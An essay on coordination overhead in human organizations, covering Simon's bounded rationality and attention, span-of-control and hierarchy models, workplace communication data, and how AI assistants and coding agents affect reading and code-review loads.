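# Coordination overhead as the limit on how organizations multiply human cognition

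## Why do people need organizations to think, and what does organizing cost?

Coordination overhead is the work a group spends on dividing tasks, keeping members informed and joining their results. Someone working alone has almost none. Two people who write a handbook together have to settle who writes which chapters, tell each other when the plan changes, and make the halves fit. In a large company or ministry, whole departments do little else. People form groups to get more done, but this overhead reduces that gain, so a group that doubles in size often produces less than twice as much.

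Researchers in management, psychology and software engineering have studied coordination overhead in human groups for decades. Developers now run many AI agents at once on a single task. An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. Copies of one model start with the same training, and nobody has to wait for them to learn the job, so they may avoid some of this overhead. Why does adding people who work in parallel usually increase output less than proportionally, and must the same be true of copies of an AI? To answer that, we first need to explain why people organize at all despite the overhead.

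### The limits of a single mind

The standard account comes from Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist and early AI researcher who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. His work ranged from municipal government to computer science, but Heukelom (2007), in *What Simon Says*, finds one theme throughout: how people organize themselves to make decisions together, and so become more rational than any of them could be alone.

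The idea grew out of Simon's 1934–35 study of public recreation in Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the program's aims and did not seem to be fighting over territory, yet they argued constantly about how to split money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. The textbook economic solution was to shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) concluded that the agency heads did not do this because they could not. Nobody could measure what a dollar of either activity produced, and one head pictured a playground as a patch of green in a gray city while the other pictured a place where children played under adult guidance.

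Bounded rationality is Simon's term for decision making by minds with limited knowledge, time and computing power. *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994), a lecture note on Simon's early work, describes their limits. People know the consequences of their choices only in part, have to imagine how much they will value results they have not yet experienced, and think of only a few of the possible options. The decision maker in textbook theory, by contrast, knows every option, knows or can calculate what follows from each, is certain how much each outcome is worth, and can rank all outcomes on one scale.

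Simon's 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described how a mind like this can still choose sensibly. It can take the first option that is good enough, a rule he called satisficing. In one of his examples, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable. Offers arrive one after another, and the owner may have to take or refuse each before seeing the next, so the first buyer who meets the price gets the house. The owner doesn't need to rank $16,000 against $25,000. In the paper's notation, each outcome *s* has a value V(*s*) of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The chooser picks out a set S′ of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all lie inside S′, and stops on finding one. The standard for good enough, called the "aspiration level", rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, which keeps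 the search from going on forever.

Searching selectively can greatly reduce the number of possibilities a person has to consider. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. A computer checking a billion sequences a second would need about thirty million years to get through them. By looking only for moves that led to a clearly won position, and then exploring the opponent's replies, Simon reduced the search to fewer than 100 lines in each of the two positions he tried. Two positions are thin evidence about how players think, and he admitted that the paper rested on "casual empiricism", but the estimate of 10²⁴ sequences is enough to rule out exhaustive calculation.

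Economists replied that searching takes time and effort, so a person who stops at a good-enough option may simply be optimizing with that time and effort included. George Stigler built an influential theory along these lines in 1961. Simon granted that settling for good enough and optimizing might coincide in the long run, if aspirations adapt. But he objected that optimizing the search requires estimating how much effort more searching would take and what it would yield, in a situation that is already too complicated to work out. The house seller could calculate the best acceptance price for every day on the market given the probability distribution of future offers, but people in general do not have that kind of information.

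### What an organization adds

If people could think without limit, organizations would need little structure. Simon wrote in 1955 that under the textbook assumptions most questions about a firm's internal structure disappear. His 1958 book with James March, *Organizations*, devotes a chapter to cognitive limits. *Attention and organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, quotes the book's conclusion that without boundaries to rationality "there could be no stable organizational structure". In his Nobel lecture, Simon called organizations "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute".

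Organizations work by reducing what each person has to think about. An aim like "the general welfare" is too vague to act on, so someone replaces it with subgoals that people can observe and measure, and gives each subgoal to a specialist. Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1997, first published in 1947) gives the example of a fire department. Its chief can concentrate on fires because someone else weighs fire protection against parks. A chief who could reopen that question might decide that parks mattered more and turn the department into a recreation service.

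Simon calls what the chief takes as given a premise, which can be a value to pursue or a fact to work from. Simonsen cites a park foreman who chooses among mowing, planting, road maintenance and clean-up. The values are standards of appearance and cleanliness set by legislation and social custom, and the facts are the budget, work methods and unit costs. These premises leave the foreman a problem small enough for one person to think through. Jonaityte and Warglien describe an organizational hierarchy as nested premises, in which higher-level decisions constrain lower-level ones.

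An organization can settle a recurring choice once by adopting a routine, which March and Simon call a "performance program". Training works similarly, since an employee who already knows the approved solution needs less supervision. These ideas have remained influential. Anderson and Lemken (2019), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Influence of March and Simon’s Organizations*, analyzed 1,400 articles from top management journals and found that cognitive limits and routines accounted for half of the contexts in which authors had cited the book since 1990. Despite its influence, the account could still be incomplete.

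This account is probably incomplete, because it treats an organization as a group of people solving one problem together. According to *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), Simon generally treats decision making in an organization as reasonably rational. Richard Cyert and March, whose 1963 book Jonaityte and Warglien summarize, started instead from members who want different things. A firm under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers may deal with one demand and then the other, without ever reconciling them. Some meetings in any firm therefore settle whose wishes prevail, and these would continue even if everyone could think without limit.

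### Dividing, informing, joining

Simon gives the example of ten people who set out to build a boat, each with a plan they don't share with the others. The boat will probably not be very seaworthy, and they would do better if all ten followed a mediocre design. But then somebody has to draw the design, get it to the other nine, and make sure the pieces fit. In a later abstract, Simon describes the traditional theory of organization as an attempt to solve two problems of this kind: how to divide work so that the need for coordination stays manageable, and how to build mechanisms, especially authority, to coordinate the parts.

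Dividing work has side effects even when people do it well, because those given a subgoal tend to see everything in terms of it. Simon and his colleague Dearborn studied what business executives considered the main problem of a company described in a casebook. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization. This was a single case, but the pattern matches the Milwaukee dispute. The tendency also makes it harder to combine the results of divided work. Department heads who identify with their departments are poorly placed to weigh their own budgets against anyone else's, so Simon thought organizations need a central budget office with no department of its own to defend.

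Herbert Simon wrote in *Administrative Behavior* that headquarters staff imagine they have communicated their advice once they have worded a bulletin precisely and put enough copies in the right compartments, but that such messages very often fail to change anyone's work. Information also has to travel upward and sideways, since the people doing the work often know things that nobody else can find out in time. Every message that gets through uses some of the recipient's attention, the limited capacity to take in and act on information.

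These descriptions, from an experienced observer, identify where the time goes but do not measure how much goes there or how fast that amount grows with group size.

### How the cost can grow with size

Size may matter for coordination because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of people. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, since each person can pair with *n* − 1 others and multiplying by *n* counts every pair twice. Five people have 10 pairs and twenty people have 190, which is nineteen times the pairs for four times the people. These are only possible links, and most pairs of employees in a large company never communicate.

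Suppose everyone in a group keeps in touch with everyone else, and each link takes 2% of the working week of both people in it (an invented figure). In a group of five, each person has 4 links and loses 8% of the week, so the group does the work of 4.6 undisturbed people. In a group of twenty, each person has 19 links and loses 38%, so the group does the work of 12.4, about 2.7 times as much with four times the people. Total output peaks at around 25 people. At fifty, each person has only 2% of the week left, and the group does the work of one.

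No organization of fifty could run with every pair of members coordinating directly, which is a good part of the practical case for hierarchy. In a group of twenty where everyone except the person at the top reports to one superior, there are 19 reporting lines instead of 190 pairs. But messages then pass through intermediate supervisors, who, as Simon noted, elaborate and modify what they transmit, and each supervisor can deal with only so many people.

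Returns are sublinear when output grows by a smaller factor than the number of workers, as it does in the invented example between five people and twenty. A convenient way to express how sublinear they are is the scaling exponent, written λ (lambda), in the relation

output ∝ N^λ

where N is the number of workers. Multiplying the workforce by some factor *k* multiplies output by *k*^λ. At λ = 1, output keeps pace with the workforce. At λ = 0.6, ten times the workers give about 4 times the output, and a thousand times the workers give about 63 times. Output per worker has by then fallen to about 6% of where it started. The table gives the factor by which output grows for several values of λ, chosen for illustration.

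| λ | 10 times the workers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 40 | 251 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |

Differences in λ matter far more at large scale. Lowering λ from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces output by a little over a third in a group that has grown tenfold, and by three quarters in a group that has grown a thousandfold.

A real group may have different exponents at different sizes, so a single exponent is only a summary. In the invented example, λ is about 0.7 between five and twenty people and turns negative once the group is so large that each newcomer lowers total output. Fred Brooks's rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later describes this kind of loss. We also can't tell from λ alone why output lags behind headcount. People may be spending time coordinating, waiting for earlier steps to finish,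 or unknowingly duplicating work, or the latest recruits may be less able than the first.

The exponent for copies of an AI depends largely on which of these causes dominates. If λ stays below 1 for people mainly because human minds take in and pass on information slowly, copies of one model could have a much higher exponent. If the main cause is that the work has steps that must come in order and pieces that must fit together, it will limit the copies too.

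## Why does attention run short when information is plentiful?

Sending a report to a hundred colleagues takes hardly longer than sending it to one, but a hundred people then have to read it. In a 1971 lecture, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", Herbert Simon argued that attention had become the scarce resource. He observed that whether a place has too many rabbits depends on how much lettuce it has. Information likewise uses up the attention of its recipients, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". This can happen even if people's capacity stays the same, because more information competes for the same working hours. The blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts from the lecture.

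Simon added that recipients bear most of the cost of information. He suggested that his friends recalculate the cost of their newspaper to include the time they spent reading it. If someone takes half an hour to write an office memo and 200 colleagues spend three minutes each reading it, the readers spend ten hours in total, twenty times as much as the writer. The writer notices only the half hour, and so has little reason to shorten the memo or send it to fewer people.

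Faster equipment can worsen the shortage of attention. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind on incoming dispatches whenever world events were lively. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and the others who had to read the dispatches could cope with the larger volume.

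### A rule for saving attention

Simon proposed a design rule for any new computer or department that handles information. *Information and Attention*, a commentary on the lecture, states that such a unit relieves the rest of the organization only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". The saving is the amount of information the unit takes in that other people used to receive, minus the amount it sends out. A unit can achieve a saving by storing material that people would otherwise have to take in, or by condensing it into something quicker to read. Simon therefore wanted designers to begin with how much information a system could keep away from people, rather than their usual starting point of how much it could supply.

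Suppose ten analysts each write a daily report for one manager, and each report takes 12 minutes to read (all the figures are invented). The manager spends two hours a day reading. With forty analysts, reading would fill an eight-hour day. Now suppose a summarizer, either a person or a program, reads every report and forwards only the results far enough from plan to need a decision. On average, one report in five contains such a result, and the manager needs five minutes for each.

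| What the manager reads | Daily reading, 10 analysts | Daily reading, 40 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Every report | 120 minutes | 480 minutes |
| Every report and a 15-minute overview | 135 minutes | 495 minutes |
| Exceptions only | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

With ten analysts, the summarizer replaces 120 minutes of the manager's reading with 10, saving 110 minutes. If the manager still reads the reports, an overview only adds to the load, however good it is. The rule also counts only information that somebody previously received. A new market research office might condense twenty hours of outside reading into a ten-minute digest. If nobody in the firm used to do that reading, the digest saves no attention and adds ten minutes to the manager's day, though it may well be worth the time.

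If the summarizer is a person, somebody still spends two hours a day reading. When the summarizer reads for only one manager, the organization loses a little time overall and benefits only if the manager's time is scarcer than the summarizer's. If five managers would otherwise have read the reports, the same two hours save them 550 minutes in total. But forty analysts' reports also fill a human summarizer's day, so a larger organization needs several summarizers and someone to combine their summaries. A program that reads at negligible cost would avoid this limit.

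Companies relied on exceptions long before the lecture. Jonaityte and Warglien describe a 1954 study in which Simon and others examined the controller's department, which handles a company's accounts, in seven organizations. Managers used accounting figures both as a score card, to see whether they were doing well, and to decide which problems to look into.

### What a filter leaves out

In the example, ten analysts produce about 500 exceptions in a working year of 250 days. A summarizer that catches 98% of them misses ten a year, and the manager, who no longer sees the reports, has no easy way to find out. A filter that checks each report separately can also miss patterns across reports. Four analysts might each mention that customers are paying a few days late. None of the delays counts as an exception, but someone who read all four reports might suspect that the customers were in trouble.

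Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same 1971 panel, raised a related objection. In Caulfield's summary, Deutsch treated attention as a whole cycle: a person recognizes something worth noticing, keeps track of it, asks what it resembles, chooses and carries out a response, and learns from the result. Asking what something resembles takes memory, and an organization that discards too much has little to compare new events with. Deutsch therefore accepted some redundancy, so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate important information. Redundancy takes more attention. If the manager in the example also read two full reports a day, chosen at random, they would spend 34 minutes a day reading instead of 10, but would gradually learn how much the summarizer was missing.

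Scarce attention can also make an organization rigid. Jonaityte and Warglien summarize a 2006 economic model by Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos in which team members share the same interests, but each sees only the conditions affecting their own task. A member who notices a change can adapt to it or follow the standard procedure. Adapting helps only if colleagues take in the member's message about it and adjust too. When attention is short they may not, so the member does better to follow the procedure even though it no longer fits. Dividing the work more finely makes this worse because there are more tasks to coordinate. Attention therefore limits how much a group can benefit from specialization, even when everyone works hard toward the same goals.

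In 1997, the management scholar William Ocasio built these ideas into a broader theory, the attention-based view of the firm. It holds that a firm's actions depend on which issues its decision makers notice and spend time on, which in turn depends on their situation, including the firm's procedures and communication channels. Two firms with the same information could therefore act quite differently. Joseph et al. (2024), in *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm*, describe the view as an open research program. Jonaityte and Warglien found very few experiments in the field and report Ocasio's own complaint that its findings do not accumulate. The theory helps explain why firms overlook things, but it doesn't quantify the hours that communication takes.

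### How much working time communication takes

Software logs give better figures than people's recollections. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) logged the activity of 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms before a randomized trial of Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. The average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email, which the researchers call a "communication overhead cost", and 5.2 hours in video meetings. Together that is about 17 hours, over two fifths of a 40-hour week, not counting chat, phone calls or in-person conversations.

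The email figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted an email session as ongoing until the worker had gone 15 minutes without opening another message. An earlier report on the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), covered over 6,000 workers at 56 firms and measured only the time spent reading messages. Workers spent 2.8 hours a week reading about 164 messages. The total time people spend on email, including writing it, presumably lies between the two figures.

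Workers in the trial had about 26 hours a week without email activity, counting only blocks of at least half an hour during the regular workday. In a 40-hour week, email would have broken up the other 14 or so. Chat messages, calls and visits could still interrupt the email-free blocks, so the undisturbed time was probably shorter.

Some people carry far more of this load than others. At the firms that shared job titles, managers without the assistant read 199 messages a week and other staff read 131. Reworked's *Meeting Overload or Not, There's Still Room to Improve Collaboration* gives figures for 86,737 employees, of whom more than 50,000 had at most one meeting a day and fewer than 1% had five or more. A few crucial people in an organization can therefore run short of attention while most of the staff have time to spare. Surveys may miss this. Logs from nine organizations showed a lighter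 meeting load than surveys do, and CMSWire suggests this is because people with few meetings are less likely to answer questions about meetings. It adds that people tend to overestimate their own meeting time.

There is much less evidence on how the load changes with organization size. The calendar software company Clockwise reports 13.9 hours of meetings a week in organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees, 16.2 in midsize ones and 15.8 in those with 10,000 or more. These are a vendor's figures, and calendars include meetings that people skip. Still, meeting time per person is only about 14% higher in the largest organizations than in the smallest, which have at most a tenth as many employees. Because large organizations do not keep every pair of employees in touch, much of the burden of size probably takes other forms, such as layers of management and slow decisions.

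Counting meetings can also mislead. In *Collaborating During Coronavirus*, DeFilippis, Impink and colleagues (2020) analyzed email and meeting records from 3.1 million users in 16 large metropolitan areas. After the lockdowns began, people attended more meetings, and larger ones, but the meetings were shorter. Total meeting time fell, even though the workday grew longer.

### Does AI reduce the reading or add to it?

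An AI assistant can do the condensing that Simon had in mind. In the Copilot trial, which ran from September 2023 to October 2024, access to the assistant cut time on email by an average of 1.3 hours a week. People who used it in at least half the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%, and replied to about as many conversations as before. The researchers could not see the emails' contents, so they could not check whether anyone missed something important. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the assistant.

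Meeting time did not change, although people used the assistant more in meetings than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that anyone can reorganize their own inbox, but shortening a meeting requires agreement from coworkers, most of whom did not have the assistant. Today's AI is far more capable and could save more time on email, but a better summary still does not get a group to agree on a shorter meeting.

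AI also makes it much easier to produce things that other people must read. In January 2026 the open-source project cURL stopped paying rewards for reports of security bugs. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) write in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* that a surge of poor AI-generated reports had taken up the maintainers' attention and contained little they could act on.

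The same problem arises inside companies in code review, where a developer reads a colleague's proposed change before it joins the shared program. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and one hour to review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, a team can finish 3.5 times as many changes in the same working time, but reviewing rises from a seventh of that time to half. If AI-written changes are harder to follow and take two hours to review, the team finishes only 2.3 times as many. Even if writing took no time at all, one-hour reviews would limit the team to seven times as many changes.

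In the survey behind *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), many developers expected to read more code and write less. A year later, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large software company. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-written code, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Overly large changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. These figures rely on developers' memories, and 9% of those invited responded, so people struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond.

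The interviews suggest one reason each review may now take more attention. Reviewers used to skim the work of colleagues whose code usually worked and save their effort for beginners. That doesn't work when they can't tell how closely the author has looked at what an AI wrote, and one developer now reviews every change as closely as an intern's. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents also called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a minor or major problem.

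Most reviewers also use AI. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 68% said it had made their reviewing faster and 11% said slower, while 78% said it had improved quality and 4% said it had worsened it. Yet those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. A backlog can also grow even as each review gets faster, if the rate of incoming changes rises more.

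Evidence from open-source software is consistent with this. Xu and colleagues compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's AI reviewer with 1,902 who did not. The adopters reviewed about 10% more proposed changes, with about 14% more comments on each. The increase could reflect a heavier burden or more work getting done, and maintainers who expected a rush may have been more likely to adopt the tool. With AI review, changes from human accounts merged slightly faster, while those from automated accounts merged more slowly. Most of the automated accounts were rule-based bots, not AI agents, so this result is weak evidence about code that AI writes. The advantage of AI review also shrank as changes grew larger, which would limit its usefulness if AI-written changes tend to be large.

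An AI filter can have its own blind spots. Xu and colleagues cite research on academic peer review in which AI reviewers agreed with each other more than human reviewers did, and authors could raise their scores with superficial AI rewriting. Several similar AI reviewers may therefore all miss a flaw that a mixed group of people might have caught.

In the company study, one of the remedies developers found most helpful was moving work back to the author, for example by having authors check their changes before asking a colleague to look. This fits Simon's rule, because the checking happens before the change takes up anyone else's attention. It also puts some of the burden on the person who decides how much to send.

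## How many people can one manager direct?

Managers read more messages than their staff do, and each person they supervise adds to the load. A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. The span determines how many managers an organization needs and how many layers they form.

Early advice on how many people one manager can direct came from armies. In 1921 the British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote that the average human brain can handle three to six others. He thought a boss with two deputies would not have enough to do, three would keep the boss fairly busy, and six would give most bosses a ten-hour day. Hamilton wanted groups of three near the top of an organization and groups of six near the bottom, where each person has less responsibility. Lyndall Urwick, a British management writer, helped carry the rule into business. The rule rested on experience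 and anecdotes, such as Hamilton's account of a politician who took over munitions, gave seventeen subordinates direct access, and nearly died of overwork.

### Counting relationships

V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, tried to give the rule a mathematical basis in a 1933 paper, which Gulick and Urwick (1937) reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. Graicunas thought managers underestimate their burden because they count only the people who report to them. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, Tom also has to consider how each behaves when the other is in the room and what each thinks of the other.

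For a manager with *n* subordinates, Graicunas counted three kinds of relationship:

- **Direct:** the manager deals with each subordinate alone, which gives *n*.
- **Cross:** each subordinate has a relationship with each of the *n* − 1 others. Dick's view of Harry counts separately from Harry's view of Dick, so there are *n*(*n* − 1).
- **Group:** the manager deals with one subordinate while others are present. Each of the other *n* − 1 people is either there or not, which allows 2^(*n*−1) combinations. One of these has nobody else present, so each subordinate has 2^(*n*−1) − 1 group relationships, and the total is *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1).

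Adding these together gives

*n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1).

Four subordinates give 44 relationships, five give 5 × (16 + 4) = 100, and six give 6 × (32 + 5) = 222. Graicunas also calculated a lower total by counting each pair and each group only once. That total rises from 41 with five subordinates to 78 with six, so adding one person still nearly doubles it.

Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five subordinates, and probably only four. This limit comes from his assumption that a supervisor can keep track of at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, not from the formula itself. Those are exactly the numbers the formula gives for four subordinates. If he had assumed 30 and 186, the same reasoning would have led to six.

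Most of these relationships also never matter. With twelve subordinates the formula gives 24,708, and a manager who spent one minute a week on each would need over 400 hours a week. Yet twelve is close to the average span in the United States today. Graicunas partly conceded the point, writing that cross and group relationships matter much less when subordinates' tasks are not connected. A British general commanding a division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. In *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974), Urwick likewise exempted the lowest level of supervision, where people repeat the same operation and supervisors can judge each person's work from output figures.

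The exception is more useful than the formula because it suggests that a manager's load depends on how much subordinates' work interacts, and that no single number suits every job.

### Span against layers

The drawback of narrow spans is that the same workforce needs more layers of managers. Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, compared the management principles of the time to proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. Experts advised organizations to keep spans narrow, but also to minimize the number of levels a matter must pass through before somebody acts on it.

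Simon showed this with two plans for reorganizing a small health department. One adds a medical officer, a chief inspector and a head nurse between the health officer and the rest of the staff, on the grounds that having all eleven employees report directly overloads the health officer with details. The other removes such a layer because it is said to cause delays and keep the four best-trained employees busy with administration. The chief inspector and head nurse return to ordinary inspecting and nursing, a secretary takes over their scheduling, and nine people report to the health officer. Both plans sound reasonable, and the principles offer no way to choose between them. Simon complained that people who favored narrow spans had proposed three, five or even eleven without explaining how they chose the number.

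At a span of ten workers per manager, 10,000 workers need 1,000 first-level managers, who need 100 managers above them, then 10, then 1. Other spans work the same way, with the number of managers at each level rounded up.

| Span | Layers of managers | Total managers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 2,501 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,111 |
| 25 | 3 | 417 |

Cutting the span from ten to five adds 1,390 managers and two layers. The extra layers also slow down dealings between departments. If two workers' only common superior is the top manager, a dispute between them has to go up six layers instead of four, and the decision has to come back down through the same layers.

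### What gets lost between layers

Each layer is also another chance for a message to change. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass on stories and drawings in a chain, each working from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few steps, and after eighteen people had redrawn an owl, the drawing looked like a cat.

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, built a model of the firm on this effect, which he called control loss. Each subordinate carries out a fraction α of what the superior intended, and the fractions multiply from layer to layer. If α is 0.9, workers under four layers of managers carry out 0.9⁴, or 66%, of what the top manager intended, and workers under six layers carry out 53%. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote and restate the model in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational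 uncontrollability*.

Williamson gave two reasons for the loss. People distort messages as they pass them on, and top managers whose time is already full can learn about a new part of the firm only by learning less about the old parts. Both reasons apply even when everyone works hard and shares the boss's goals, though Williamson expected the loss to be worse when they don't.

A loss of 10% per layer hardly lowers the scaling exponent λ. At a span of ten, one more layer allows ten times the workers and gives nine times the useful output, so λ is about 0.95. The loss can still limit the size of a firm, because the firm pays full wages for work that only partly serves its aims. Suppose a worker who did exactly what the top manager wanted would bring in twice what it costs to employ that worker and a share of the managers. At a span of ten and an α of 0.9, total profit is highest with six layers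 of managers and a million workers. If α is 0.8, it is highest with two layers and a hundred workers. The model gives a good reason to expect some limit, but predicting where it lies would require knowing α very precisely.

α probably also depends on the span, since a manager with five subordinates can give each of them twice as much time as a manager with ten. In the firm with 10,000 workers, suppose managers with a span of five get 90% of their intentions carried out. Managers with a span of ten then need to achieve only about 85% for the firm as a whole to do equally well, because there are two fewer layers. The wider span also saves 1,390 salaries.

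Economists have disputed how far control loss limits firms. In 1978 Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued that it sets no limit if employees cannot tell when their supervisors are checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this conclusion needs bold extra assumptions. Williamson's model also depends on a strong assumption, that nothing systematically makes up for the losses. Bartlett's storytellers relied on word of mouth, but a firm can send everyone the same written instruction, and its head can inspect a workshop in person. People still misread instructions, but the loss need not multiply at every layer.

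### Why combining information takes time

Even if every message arrived intact, a hierarchy would need time to bring information together. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modeled managers as information processors of limited capacity. Suppose a firm wants to find the best of 1,024 investment projects, and a manager needs one unit of time to read a project and compare it with the best one so far. One manager working alone needs 1,024 units. If 32 managers divide the projects equally, each finds the best of 32 in 32 units. Half the managers then pass their winners to the other half, who make one comparison each, leaving 16 projects. Four more rounds of this leave one project, for a total of 37 units.

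In general, *N* items and *P* managers take at least

*N*/*P* + log₂ *P*

units of time, the formula that Schulte and Grüner (2003) give in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*. Adding managers shortens the first part and lengthens the second. With 512 managers the decision takes 2 + 9 = 11 units, so sixteen times as many managers make it only 3.4 times as fast. With 1,024 managers it still takes 11, and any further managers would have nothing to do. Even with unlimited help, then, the time grows with the logarithm of the number of items. About a million projects would take at least 21 units. Faster readers would shorten each unit, but they would need just as many rounds, because nobody can compare two winners before someone has found them.

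A hierarchy lets the time needed grow only logarithmically with the number of projects. If all the managers reported to a single boss, the boss would have to read every result. The best such arrangement for 1,024 projects has 32 subordinates and takes 64 units of time, and for a million projects it takes about 2,000. In Radner's fastest hierarchy, the head of 512 managers has only nine direct subordinates. They sit at different levels, and the head also examines projects instead of waiting for reports. When Schulte and Grüner allowed for managers sometimes picking the wrong project in a comparison, the fastest hierarchy was also more likely to find the best project than either of two more regular designs.

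These results apply to tasks such as finding a total or a maximum, where people can combine partial results in the same way as the original items. Designing a car is harder to divide like this, because the best engine and the best body may not fit together. Delay also matters more when conditions change quickly. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, identify delay as a disadvantage of size, because by the time a large organization has combined its information, some of that information is out of date. They weigh this against two advantages of size: spreading different risks, and sharing information and costs.

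Most organizations face a steady stream of problems, so they also care how many they can handle. Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, studied how to process such a stream at the lowest cost. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, illustrate the difference with batches of four items, where reading an item or a colleague's report takes one unit of time.

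| Arrangement | Time to finish a batch | Total work per batch | A new batch can start every |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads all four | 4 units | 4 units | 4 units |
| Two people read two each, and one then reads the other's report | 3 units | 5 units | 3 units |
| Two people read two each, and a third reads both reports | 4 units | 6 units | 2 units |

The three-person team gets through twice as many batches as one person. But three people working separately, each taking every third batch, would get through three times as many, because nobody would spend time reading reports. Sharing a batch therefore helps only if it makes people faster, for example because each handles just one kind of item. Bolton and Dewatripont likewise conclude that people should work together in a firm when the gains from specializing outweigh the time spent taking in each other's messages, and should delegate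 only when they are overloaded.

In Luis Garicano's 2000 model of knowledge hierarchies, workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the harder ones up to someone who knows more, so only a few people have to learn the rare solutions. As an invented example, suppose each worker meets 40 problems a week and can solve 36. The other four go to the manager, who spends 15 minutes on each. Each worker takes up one hour of the manager's week, so a manager working 40 hours can support 40 workers. If workers can solve only 32 of their problems, the manager can support only 20 workers. The number returns to 40 if better communication halves the time each question takes.

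According to the theory of knowledge-based hierarchies, one manager can direct many people when workers are well trained and communication is easy. In their review, *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) report that the first empirical studies have confirmed many of the theory's main implications, although both economists helped develop the theory.

### What spans are in practice

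Spans have grown at the top of large American companies. NBER's *The Flattening of Corporate Management* summarizes a study by Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf of more than 300 firms that averaged almost 50,000 employees. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from four in 1986 to seven around the turn of the century.

More recent figures from Gallup cover managers at all levels. The average number of people reporting to a US manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2013. A minority of very large teams accounts for much of this. HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) reports that, in Gallup's data, 66% of managers have fewer than 10 reports, 22% have 10 to 24, and 13% have 25 or more. Allwork.Space's *Managers are being stretched thin as average team size jumps to 12*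 (2026) reports that the median is still five or six. That is within the range Hamilton recommended a century ago. But an employee is more likely to be in a large team than a manager is to lead one, because large teams contain more employees. Gallup's figures imply that at least a quarter of team members share their manager with 24 or more others.

These spans show what companies do, which may differ from what managers can do well. A manager whose team doubles can cope by giving each person half as much time. Fortune (2026) suggests that coaching and mentoring suffer first when a manager goes from six reports to twelve, and that people early in their careers lose most. The company saves on managers' salaries immediately, but these losses could take years to show up in its results.

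Much of the reasoning about what makes a wide span workable comes from models and experience. Hamilton and Graicunas both expected wider spans at lower levels, where tasks are simpler and more separate. The model in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs managers' wages against the cost of slow decisions and produces the same pattern. As speed becomes more important relative to wages, the best spans at different levels become more alike.

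The averages do not clearly confirm this pattern. Gallup's mean is higher than the seven direct reports that Rajan and Wulf found for chief executives, but its median is lower, and the two sources cover different firms and years. More frequent turnover among chief executives may also have contributed to wider spans at the top. According to Chief Executive's *Why CEOs Are Taking on More Direct Reports*, which draws on Wulf's data and the consultant Gary Neilson's experience, large teams help chief executives most when they are new.

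### People who direct AI agents

Like a manager, a developer who runs several AI coding agents assigns work, answers questions and checks results. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the software engineer Addy Osmani argues that running eight agents only lengthens the queue of work waiting for the developer's review. That is true once the developer is fully occupied, but until then another agent can still help.

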